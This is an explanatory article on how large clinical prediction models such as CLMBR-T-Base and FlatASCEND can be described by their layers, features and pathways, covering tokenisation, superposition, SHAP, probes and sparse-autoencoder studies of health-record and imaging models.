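# Understanding Large Clinical Prediction Models Through Their Layers and Pathways

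## Large clinical prediction models and the levels at which they can be described

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will have a particular outcome, such as a return to hospital within a month. For decades, most of these models were regression equations or point scores with a modest number of inputs, and a clinician could see how much each input counted. A large clinical prediction model makes the same kind of estimate with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called parameters, are learned from patient data. These models often have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a clinician would learn nothing about heart failure or sepsis by reading them one by one.

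Many of the newer models are health-record foundation models. Their developers first train a network on the coded histories of many patients, usually to predict the next event in each history, and then adapt it to particular predictions. Other large models take in chest X-rays, tissue slides or electrocardiograms. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can understand such a model at a higher level than its parameters, by describing what its layers and other internal parts do.

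### From a patient's record to a risk

CLMBR-T-Base, a health-record foundation model from Stanford University, is a convenient example because outside researchers can obtain its weights. Wornow, Thapa and colleagues (2023) released it in *EHRSHOT* with a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks. They trained it on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, using only structured data (diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results, prescriptions and demographics), not doctors' notes or images.

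The record first has to become a sequence of tokens, each an entry from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A diagnosis code is one token. A laboratory result also includes a number, so the developers divided each test's values into ten ranges and gave each range its own token. The model card of a sister model, Stanford Shah Lab's *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, gives an example in which a measurement of 26.3 becomes the token for that measurement "between 26.0 and 28.9". The network never receives the exact value, so patients with measurements of 26.1 and 28.8 produce the same token.

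The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. The row is a list of 768 numbers, which becomes the starting value of the running activation vector for that event. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular patient, so they vary between patients, while the parameters are fixed once training ends.

The vectors then pass through the 12 layers of a transformer, a kind of network in which each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the running vector.

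Attention moves information between events. The block computes three lists of numbers from each event's vector, called the query, the key and the value. To score an earlier event, it multiplies the current event's query by the earlier event's key, entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by a constant to keep the scores in a sensible range. Suppose the current event is a blood test of kidney function, and three events in view score 2, 1 and 0. The block raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It mixes the three value lists in those proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the mixture to the kidney test's running vector.

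The feed-forward block processes each event separately, using a wide row of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the event's 768 numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The block then combines the units' outputs using a second set of weights and adds the result to the running vector.

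In CLMBR-T-Base, attention can draw only on earlier events, and within one layer only on the most recent 496. Those events' vectors already hold information from further back, so 12 layers extend the reach to about 12 × 496 = 5,952 events. The mean record in the benchmark of Wornow and colleagues holds 6,174 events, so the model cannot reach the oldest events in the longest records.

What comes out at the end is a vector of 768 numbers for the latest event, which developers treat as a summary of the patient so far. During the first round of training the model compares this vector with the table row of every token in the vocabulary, and the closeness of each match becomes the probability that this token comes next. To get a risk, a developer instead fits an ordinary logistic regression on top:

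$$risk = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_{768} r_{768})}}$$

Here the *r* values make up the summary vector, and the *w* values and *b* are 769 new parameters fitted to patients whose outcome is known. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict, just before midnight on the day of admission, whether the patient will move to intensive care during the stay.

The usual measure of such predictions is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The test set for the intensive-care task has 85 cases with a transfer and 1,952 without, which makes 165,920 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs that the model puts in the right order. Because only the order counts, halving every risk the model produced would leave its AUC unchanged, though the risks themselves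 would then be badly wrong.

### Where the parameters sit

The published design of CLMBR-T-Base is detailed enough to work out roughly where its parameters are. The model card, Stanford Shah Lab's *CLMBR-T-Base*, lists 21 sources for the vocabulary, and their sizes add up to the stated 65,536 tokens. More than half of these tokens, 37,590, belong to LOINC, a coding system used mainly for laboratory tests. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) counts only 26,249 unique codes in the same model. That count is probably consistent with the 65,536 tokens, because a single laboratory code can account for up to ten tokens, one per range of values.

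The width of the feed-forward block is the only number missing from the calculation below. The calculation assumes 3,072 units, four times the width of the running vector, as is common in transformers.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | 65,536 × 768 | 50.3 million | 37% |
| Attention, 12 layers | 12 × 4 × 768 × 768 | 28.3 million | 21% |
| Feed-forward, 12 layers | 12 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 56.6 million | 42% |
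| Sum | | 135.3 million | |

Wornow and colleagues give a total of 141 million parameters, about 6 million more than the estimate. Biases and other small terms would add a fraction of a million at most. The file listing for Stanford Shah Lab's *clmbr-t-base-random*, a copy of the architecture filled with random numbers for testing code, provides an independent check. Its weights take up 541 megabytes, which at four bytes per number comes to 135 million, as in the table. Yet the card for this copy, Stanford Shah Lab's *CLMBR-T-Base-Random*, lists 144 million. For the sister model with the worked token example, which has a smaller vocabulary of 39,818 tokens, the estimate is about 117 million, the figure on its card. This assumes the same 12 layers and width, plus one vector for each of its 2,048 positions. The discrepancy for CLMBR-T-Base remains unexplained, but it is too small to change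 the rough division.

Over a third of the model's parameters are in a lookup table where each row belongs to a known clinical code. But the table's 768 columns have no names, and neither do the 85 million weights in the layers.

### Why a single weight has no clinical meaning

In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.7 for diabetes means that diabetes multiplies the odds of the outcome by *e*<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2, when the other inputs stay the same. The coefficient's meaning depends on which other inputs are in the model and, for a measured quantity, on the unit. A coefficient per gram, for example, is a thousand times the coefficient per milligram. But the analyst knows what the input is and records its unit.

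A single weight inside a network tells an analyst little because it connects two quantities that have no names. Fisher (2023) gives another reason in *The misguided intuition I had to unlearn to come to grips*, a post on the blog of the company Unlearn. Developers can often set many of a trained network's parameters to zero with hardly any loss of accuracy. But if they then give the remaining parameters new random values and retrain the reduced network, it does worse than the original. Fisher concludes that many parameters help the network learn but contribute nothing to its predictions afterwards. Those parameters have no clinical role for an analyst to find.

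Another reason is purely arithmetical and applies even to weights that matter. For example, a ReLU unit with two inputs might have incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a bias of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. We can multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10.

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights, bias | 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | 5, −3, 1 |
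| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Patient A, inputs 2 and 1: weighted sum | 0.8 | 8 |
| Patient A: after ReLU | 0.8 | 8 |
| Patient A: contribution to the next step | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Patient B, inputs 0 and 1: weighted sum | −0.2 | −2 |
| Patient B: after ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| Patient B: contribution to the next step | 0 | 0 |

The same happens for every possible patient, because ReLU(10*z*) is always 10 × ReLU(*z*). Four numbers in the model change tenfold, but every prediction stays the same. The rescaling is in effect a change of units, like converting grams to milligrams, and nobody recorded the unit. So an incoming weight of 5 is no evidence that an input matters more than it would with a weight of 0.5.

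This trick is only approximate for networks that use smoother functions than ReLU, but those networks allow other, exact changes. Doubling all the weights that produce the queries in an attention block and halving all those that produce the keys leaves every attention score, and hence every prediction, unchanged. Reordering the units of a feed-forward block also leaves predictions unchanged, provided their connections move with them, so the label "unit 212" is arbitrary too.

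Of the quantities in the table, only what the unit adds to the running vector stayed the same after the rescaling. A description of that vector, or of anything computed from it, therefore avoids this ambiguity, which is the simplest argument for describing the model at a level above its parameters.

### Several concepts in one unit

Individual units probably don't each stand for one clinical concept, because a layer can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the vocabulary alone has 26,249 codes, and a clinician would infer further concepts from several codes together.

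A toy case with two units shows how the overlap can work. Let three conditions that almost never occur together, say current pregnancy, prostate cancer and newborn jaundice, have these directions:

- pregnancy: (1, 0)
- prostate cancer: (−0.5, 0.87)
- newborn jaundice: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a condition, later parts of the network multiply each activation by the matching component of that condition's direction and add the results. For a pregnant patient, the activations are (1, 0), and the tests for the three conditions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the pregnancy test stays positive. The two units together encode three concepts, but an analyst who looked only at the first unit would see it go up for pregnancy and down for both prostate cancer and jaundice, and would struggle to say what it represents.

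If the first two conditions did occur together, the activations would be (0.5, 0.87), and each test would return only 0.5. The scheme therefore suits concepts that are rarely present at the same time. With 768 dimensions there is far more room, since two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.036 (one divided by the square root of 768). Small overlaps still add up, and a hundred other active concepts would produce noise roughly ten times as large, or 0.36, against a signal of 1.

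Medicine is a difficult setting for this because illnesses such as diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure often occur together. Training probably keeps such co-occurring concepts well apart and lets rare or mutually exclusive ones overlap, but this is a conjecture about any given clinical model until someone measures it.

### The levels of description

If concepts lie along directions, the natural unit of meaning is the direction, which researchers call a feature. Features are one of several levels at which we can describe the same model. This table gives invented examples of claims about CLMBR-T-Base at each level.

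| Level | How many there are | An example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | about 141 million | "This weight in layer 6 is 0.5." |
| Unit | 36,864 in the feed-forward blocks, if each has 3,072 | "This unit is active for patients on dialysis." |
| Feature | unknown | "This direction in layer 6 stands for raised troponin, a sign of heart damage." |
| Layer | 12 | "By layer 4 the model has combined repeated results of the same test into a trend." |
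| Pathway | unknown | "A low-sodium feature and a diuretic feature feed a later feature that raises the readmission risk." |
| Whole model | 1 | "The model ranks patients by their risk of intensive care with an AUC of 0.8." |

Units and layers are there by design, and anybody with the code can count them. Features and pathways are proposals by an analyst, who may be wrong about them. That is why their number is unknown, and why so much of the argument concerns them. A pathway is a route through several layers by which some components affect others and finally the prediction, so a claim about a pathway between features also inherits any doubt about the features. (A biological pathway, a chain of molecular interactions in the body, is a different thing.)

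A functional description is a testable statement of what a layer, feature or pathway does, without a list of its parameters. "Layer 6 handles cardiac risk" hardly qualifies, because almost any result would fit it. The claim that a particular direction represents raised troponin is easier to test. It implies that activation along that direction should be high in patients with raised troponin and low in others, and that changing this activation should shift the predictions that depend on heart damage. To look for features, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. To study pathways, they use activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another input.

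### What input attribution answers

Most of the explanations a doctor is likely to see for a clinical model's prediction divide the credit among the patient's inputs, without using the model's internal workings. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% without the patient's troponin or age, 30% with troponin alone, 20% with age alone and 50% with both. Troponin raises the predicted risk by 20 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 25 points. Age raises the predicted risk by 10 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added after troponin, so its SHAP value is 15 points. The two values add up to the full 40-point rise from 10% to 50%.

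Feature attribution measures how much each fact about a patient moved a prediction away from the baseline. A doctor may then notice that the predicted risk rests on a mistyped result. The measurements also depend on the analyst's choices, especially how to define leaving an input out, since a record with its troponin results deleted may resemble no real patient. A record can contain thousands of events, too many to test every combination, so practical versions sample combinations or group the events.

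SHAP cannot show how the model got from the inputs to the risk. The calculation uses only the model's outputs for various combinations of inputs, so two models with identical outputs receive identical SHAP values even if they work differently inside. In the example, troponin could receive 25 points because the model treats the result as a sign of a heart attack, because it treats it as a sign of failing kidneys, which can also raise troponin, or because it has learned that doctors order the test for patients who already look ill. These three models could behave very differently at a hospital with different testing practices. To tell them apart, an analyst needs either well-chosen new patients or some way of describing the steps between the inputs and the risk.

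### How far these models have reached the clinic

On the published evidence, health-record foundation models remain a research technology. None of the studies covered by a 2026 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) describes deployment, according to the review's abstract. This doesn't prove that the models are not in use, since a hospital or software company could run one without publishing a study of it. But the reviewed literature contains no record of how these models, or any explanations of them, perform in everyday care.

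The Stanford Shah Lab restricts CLMBR-T-Base to research, rules out its use in decisions that affect patients or hospital operations, and warns that it may not generalise well to other hospitals. Hegselmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried the model on UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They could map only 7,969 of the 50,702 medical codes in that data (16%) to the model's vocabulary, and these covered a quarter of the recorded events.

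Large models also don't always gain enough accuracy to justify the trouble. On the Stanford benchmark, Hegselmann and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.769 for CLMBR-T-Base and 0.777 for a much simpler model built from decision trees, which uses counts of each code in the record. The difference is well within the margin of error. The simpler model did worse when trained on only a handful of labelled patients, and also on UK Biobank, where it reached 0.708 against 0.736. The case for the large model is therefore strongest when labelled patients are scarce, but that is also when a hospital has the fewest cases of its own to check the predictions against.

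### Three positions

Researchers who want to rely on such models have proposed three approaches. Some hold that training produces identifiable functions inside the network, which people can find and check afterwards with suitable tools. Others doubt that anything found after training will be dependable enough for medicine, and want developers to build named clinical functions into the model from the start. A third group holds that thorough tests of the predictions are enough, regardless of how the model works inside. Fisher's advice to stop interpreting parameters and concentrate on prediction belongs to this third approach.

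## The case for describing a trained model by its layers and features

Researchers who expect to find functions inside a trained network usually start from its training task. A health-record foundation model is trained to predict the next event in a patient's history, such as an antibiotic, a blood culture or a move to intensive care. A serious infection makes all of these more likely. CLMBR-T-Base has 65,536 possible next tokens but only 768 numbers to summarise the patient, so it has no room for a separate summary for each token. It can save space by recording a probable infection once and using that record for many predictions. Training should favour such shared summaries, even without infection labels.

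The architecture gives a reason to expect these summaries to lie along directions. The model's score for a possible next token depends only on how far the final vector extends in the direction of that token's row, and the attention blocks compute their queries, keys and values from weighted sums of a vector's entries. The layers run in a fixed order, and a later layer can use only what earlier ones have added to the running vector. For example, a trend in kidney function can appear only after some layer has combined several kidney tests. If this is right, an analyst could list the directions, note the layer where each appears, and check the list against real patients without reading any of the 141 million parameters.

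Even so, the directions may not match anything a clinician would recognise. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Probes

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether layer 6 of a model carries information about sepsis. She runs several thousand patients' records through the model without changing its parameters, saves the layer 6 activations for each patient, and labels each patient as having had sepsis or not. She then fits a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe ranks new patients well, layer 6 contains information about sepsis in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information becomes available.

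The probe has to be simple because a large one might learn to infer sepsis from the codes still present in the activations. Its success would then reflect the probe's own computation rather than the clinical model's.

Even a simple probe can succeed just because the patient's codes are in the input and the layers pass them along. So a careful analyst also fits one classifier to plain counts of the codes and another to the activations of an untrained copy of the network with random parameters. The trained layers have done something useful only if their probe beats both. Even then, the model may not use the information the probe finds to make its own predictions.

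Probes also find only the features that the analyst thought to label. To list all the features in a layer, the analyst needs a method that identifies candidate directions without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector using a few features from a large dictionary, needs no labels. In the TopK version, the calculation for an activation *h* is

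$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder, on the left, gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activation, *h*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction. Because the autoencoder can use only *K* features for each activation, the loss is lowest when the dictionary contains directions that recur across many patients.

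The earlier two-unit example of superposition can show the arithmetic. It had pregnancy at (1, 0), prostate cancer at (−0.5, 0.87) and newborn jaundice at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned exactly these directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, has no biases, and keeps only one feature (*K* = 1).

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.9) | (−0.5, −1.0) |
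| Pregnancy score | 0.90 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Prostate cancer score | −0.36 | 0.98 | −0.62 |
| Jaundice score | −0.54 | −0.58 | 1.12 |
| Feature kept | pregnancy | prostate cancer | jaundice |
| Reconstruction | (0.90, 0) | (−0.49, 0.85) | (−0.56, −0.97) |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

Each patient now has one active feature with an obvious name. The errors add up to 0.026. The activations average (0, 0), and their squared distances from that average add up to 3.04. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the first total to the second, here about 0.99. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the autoencoder did no better than giving every patient the average activation.

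The limit on *K* is a problem when concepts occur together. The activation that combined pregnancy and prostate cancer scored only 0.5 on each. Keeping one of them loses about three quarters of the activation's squared length, while keeping both loses a quarter. Analysts of real models therefore allow more active features, which makes the description of every event longer.

The autoencoder returns numbered directions without names, so a person, or increasingly a language model, has to look at the events that activate each feature and propose a label.

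### Ten layers of a health-record model

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied this method from input to output in FlatASCEND, a health-record model they had introduced in a companion paper, *FlatASCEND* (2026). The model has 14.5 million parameters, about a tenth as many as CLMBR-T-Base, and predicts both the next event and the time until it happens. They trained one version on MIMIC-IV, which covers 425,000 hospital admissions and includes much intensive-care data, and another on INSPECT, which covers about 19,000 Stanford outpatients.

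FlatASCEND's running vector has 384 numbers. The team recorded it at ten points, from the input (layer 0) through eight transformer layers to a final rescaling step (layer 9), and trained a separate autoencoder at each point. Each autoencoder converted the 384 numbers into 3,072 features, of which 16 could be active at a time. Each has about 2.4 million parameters, so the ten together have roughly 24 million, more than FlatASCEND itself. The list of features is longer than the original vector, but a reader can look up when each feature is active.

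On INSPECT, the features changed a great deal between the input and layer 6:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Mean number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The layer 0 results are close to what the design guarantees. At that point the vector contains only the current token and the time since the previous event, because no attention block has yet added anything else. The vocabulary has 220 tokens, so a dictionary of 3,072 features has room for all of them.

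By layer 6, each feature is active on about 30 token types, or 14% of the vocabulary. Sainsbury and colleagues interpret this as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. The count shows that the features depend on more than the current token. But it cannot show that the 30 types are related, because a feature that responded to an arbitrary mixture of events would also have a high count.

The team therefore checked whether each feature's activity was concentrated in one category. For 92.2% of layer 6 features, more than half of the activity fell within a single category. This threshold is easy to meet because 150 of the 220 tokens are laboratory results, so a feature that was active equally often on every token would have 68% of its activity in that category. Such a feature would fail a stricter threshold of 80%, which 61.9% of the features met. Still, "laboratory tests" is a broad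 category, and a feature active only within it could respond to both sodium and troponin.

Some individual features match recognisable clinical patterns. One MIMIC-IV feature at layer 6 is most active on troponin results in the highest fifth, which account for 30% of its activity, and also responds to high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It was the strongest single predictor of death among all the features. Another responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of patients sedated on a ventilator. No single token stands for that state, so the model seems to have combined several drugs to represent it. Other layer 6 features respond mostly to one token. Warfarin accounts for 84% of one feature's activity, and an INSPECT feature responds almost entirely to normal sodium. The team chose its examples from features with high category concentration, so they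 are probably more clear-cut than average.

### The dip in explained variance

The reconstructions also became less accurate deeper in the model. Sainsbury and colleagues describe the pattern as a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at layer 6 and say it appears in both datasets, but their full figures support this only for INSPECT.

| Layer | INSPECT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
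| 2 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| 8 | 0.857 | 0.886 |
| 9 | 0.860 | 0.884 |

Explained variance falls through the last layer on MIMIC-IV, and on INSPECT it recovers by only 0.012 after layer 6. The steep drop over the first few layers is the more reliable result. It is consistent with the idea that the model gradually mixes information from many events, which makes the vector harder to rebuild from 16 pieces.

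Explained variance depends heavily on how many active features the analyst allows. At layer 6 on INSPECT, it was 0.671 with 8 active features, 0.848 with the standard 16 and 0.939 with 32. Doubling the dictionary to 6,144 features raised it only from 0.848 to 0.851. An analyst can therefore capture some of the 15% that the standard setting misses by accepting longer descriptions.

### Predicting death from the sparse features

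If the features capture what the model has learned about a patient, a simple classifier should predict about as well from them as from the original activations. Sainsbury and colleagues tested this by averaging each patient's layer 6 activations over all events and fitting a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the sparse features and with plain token counts.

The first results favoured the sparse features, with AUCs of up to 0.998, but they came from complete patient records, which contain a serious leak. Near the end of a fatal stay, a record may include comfort-care orders, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory results of a dying patient. A classifier with access to these events detects a death already under way, which is of no use to a doctor deciding what to do on the second day of the stay.

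There may also have been a cruder leak, because FlatASCEND's vocabulary includes a token that marks death. The team left this token out of the token counts but does not describe leaving it out of the activations. If it was in the model's input, a sparse feature active only on that token would average exactly zero for every survivor and more than zero for everyone who died. The token would be harder to detect in the original activations, where it would be one of several hundred events averaged into 384 numbers that vary for many other reasons. This could explain why the sparse features did better than the activations from which they were computed, but the published results are not enough to tell.

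The team cut each record off at a fixed time to remove the leak. The classifier received only the first 48 hours of data for hospital patients. For outpatients, it received one year of history and predicted death within three years. The eICU database in the table covers intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals. The team used the MIMIC-IV version of FlatASCEND unchanged on this database but trained a new autoencoder.

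| Dataset and period | Sparse features | Original activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU, full record (leak) | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full record (leak) | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| INSPECT, 1 year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT, full record (leak) | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

The middle column supports the first position fairly well. Without the leak, the original activations outperform token counts on all three datasets, so the layers do more than pass the codes along. However, the margin on INSPECT is only 0.015, based on 41 deaths.

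The sparse features did much worse, except on eICU, where they lost only 0.009, well within the margin of error. On MIMIC-IV, the classifier using the original activations put about 9 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, compared with 14 for token counts and 16 for the sparse features. On both MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, a hospital that wanted readable inputs would have done better to count the codes.

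The missing information must be in the activations, since the sparse features are computed from nothing else. The autoencoder may keep large, distinct signals and drop many small ones that matter in combination. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the sparse features predicted length of stay poorly, explaining 13% of the variation on INSPECT when the original activations explained 67%. If lost detail were the whole problem, raising the number of active features from 16 to 128 should have helped. The classifier for death did improve, from an AUC of 0.929 to 0.960, but the prediction of length of stay became worse than guessing the average for everybody. The team takes this as evidence that sparse features are specialised for distinct events. All of these figures come from full records, though, and the length-of-stay regression, which had 3,072 inputs, may have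 overfitted.

### Whether the features come back, and whether they matter

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run may produce a different dictionary. The team trained three autoencoders on the same INSPECT activations, changing only the random seed, and matched the features with the most similar directions. At layer 6, only 21% of the features had a close match in every run, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Even at layer 0, where most features should correspond to one or a few tokens, only 42% did. The troponin and sedation features might therefore be missing from another analyst's dictionary of the same model. Autoencoders trained on language models have the same problem. Sainsbury and colleagues advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

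A feature that disappeared between runs could still represent something the model uses. The direct way to test this is to change the feature and see what happens to the output. For this test, the team chose warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and so raises a blood measurement called the INR.

The companion paper had already shown that FlatASCEND reproduces this effect. The method makes two copies of a patient's history up to the first dose of warfarin, then adds warfarin to one and a comparison drug to the other. The model generates many possible continuations of each. Across 500 patients, adding warfarin raised the generated INR by 0.052 of a step on a five-step scale, a small but statistically clear effect.

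In the new experiment, the team repeated this after switching off the features most active on high INR results. If the model uses these features to connect warfarin with the INR, switching them off should shrink the effect. As a control, the team switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen features.

The team switched a feature off by subtracting only that feature's contribution from the original activation, a method they call delta mode. In the worked example, patient A's activation was (0.9, 0.1) and the pregnancy feature contributed (0.9, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 0.1). Setting the feature to zero and giving the model the autoencoder's reconstruction would leave (0, 0), because this also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Delta mode reduced the background noise about 86-fold.

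| Experiment | Change in warfarin effect, INR features | Mean change, random features | Range, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

A negative number means the warfarin effect weakened, which is the predicted direction. Sainsbury and colleagues point out that the INR features had a larger impact than the average random set in three of the four experiments, but one of those three is the first row, where the effect grew. The INR features did not fall clearly outside the random range in any experiment, and the team describes the results as suggestive but not significant.

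The experiment was probably too small to give an answer either way. It used 200 patients, and the companion paper had found that a patient-level test of that size could not reliably detect even the unaltered warfarin effect. Each experiment also used only 10 to 20 random sets. With ten, the INR features would have had a one-in-eleven chance of producing the largest change by luck.

If the starting effect was near 0.052, the scaled reduction at layer 9 would have reversed it, to about −0.088. Reducing randomly chosen features changed the effect by −0.055 on average, which would have been enough to cancel it. The model's response to warfarin therefore seems easy to disturb, and the experiment gives no good reason to attribute it to the INR features in particular.

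### Features that last for hours

Some of these weaknesses may arise because the autoencoder treats every event separately, whereas a clinical state such as shock develops over hours and shows up in several measurements at once. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that standard autoencoders often find features tied to single tokens or brief moments. FlatASCEND's warfarin and sodium features fit that description.

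In their version, each dictionary entry includes a small set of clinical variables and up to four time windows in which it can be active. They trained it on five kinds of prediction model, using the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. A separate network then selects the entries most relevant to each patient's prediction. To test the selections, the team removed or replaced the underlying events and measured how much the prediction changed. By this measure, their method outperformed the alternatives, including standard attribution methods, on four of the five models. Four clinicians also rated the plausibility of the entries, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40.

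This is encouraging, since the method found usable entries in five differently built models. But the training procedure also rewards entries whose variables belong to one organ system, such as the kidneys or the lungs, so some of the dictionary's order comes from Yeo and colleagues rather than from the models. Clinicians will naturally find a dictionary ordered this way plausible, which makes the plausibility ratings weaker evidence about the models than the removal tests.

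### Ten features from a CT or MRI slice

FlatASCEND is small, and Sainsbury and colleagues say they don't know whether larger health-record models would give similar results. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to larger models mainly in medical imaging. In *Learning Biologically Relevant Features in a Pathology Foundation Model Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Le and colleagues (2024) used one on a model of tissue slides. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports features for medical devices, among others, in MAIRA-2, a radiology model that combines images with language.

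Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, measured how much a few features can capture. They ran 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans through two image models. DINOv3 is a general-purpose model that describes each slice with 1,024 numbers, and BiomedParse is a biomedical model that uses 1,536. The researchers don't report the size of either model. A vector of 1,024 numbers matches the standard "large" vision transformer, which has 24 layers. The calculation used earlier for CLMBR-T-Base then gives 24 × 12 × 1,024², or about 300 million parameters, roughly twenty times as many as FlatASCEND. Width alone isn't enough for a similar estimate of BiomedParse, because its image encoder began as a different kind of network, called Focal, according to *BiomedParse* (2024).

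The autoencoders had nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. Each level had to reconstruct the activations by itself, which pushes the broadest patterns into the first 128 features. The team then fitted probes for five properties of a slice: scan type, slice orientation, the patient's sex and age group, and which anatomical structures are visible (as listed in the code repository, pwesp's *SAIL*). The team held back all slices from three institutions for testing, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scanner from the training data.

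Probes on the full set of numbers reached an average AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. Wesp and colleagues report that probes on only the top ten sparse features recovered 87.8% and 82.4% of this performance, but they don't give the formula. If they divided one AUC by the other, the percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing alone gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
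|---|---|---|
| AUC from the full activations | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Reported recovery with ten features | 87.8% | 82.4% |
| AUC this implies | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "Recovery" from pure guessing | 55% | 55% |
| Share of the improvement over guessing | 73% | 61% |

On this reading, ten features keep about three quarters of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and three fifths of DINOv3's. That is still a large share for ten features out of a dictionary of thousands, and it supports the claim that information about anatomy is concentrated in a few directions.

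The team also ran a check missing from the FlatASCEND study, training autoencoders on the activations of a BiomedParse network with random parameters. The resulting features reached AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651, so most of the useful structure comes from training. Yet the explained variance of these autoencoders reached 0.915, compared with at most 0.841 for the trained DINOv3. High explained variance is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything meaningful, and FlatASCEND's values of 0.85 to 0.90 at layer 6 deserve little weight by themselves.

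The tasks limit what a clinician can conclude from recovery. The scans show normal anatomy, and a radiologist can tell a CT from an MRI, or a kidney from a lung, at a glance without a foundation model. Detecting a small tumour or an early bleed might depend on faint signals outside the top ten features, much as predicting the risk of death in MIMIC-IV depended on information that the sparse features had lost. Recovery also measures only what a new probe can extract from the features. The experiment did not alter any feature to test whether the image model relies on it.

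### Features that predict disease at other hospitals

The strongest evidence so far that such features track disease comes from Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of three models, one each for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. The model for the reports is a language model with 8 billion parameters. The autoencoders produced 4,285 features, and they tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years after the scan.

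At the usual threshold of 0.05, thousands of the 604,185 combinations tested would look significant by chance. After the team divided the threshold by the number of tests, 4,463 combinations involving 397 features still passed. They then froze the autoencoders and measured the same features in new patients. At the original site, 69% of the associations held up, and at a second site 74% did. At a third site, in another state, too few patients had laboratory results to include the laboratory features, and 55% of the remaining associations held up.

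Doctors would expect many of the associations. A feature from the radiology reports that corresponds to cirrhosis and enlarged veins predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 2.6. The CT model's features for calcium and fatty deposits in the arteries predicted heart disease more consistently across sites than the matching features from the reports. No single feature isolated the loss of protein in urine, which doctors use to stage kidney disease.

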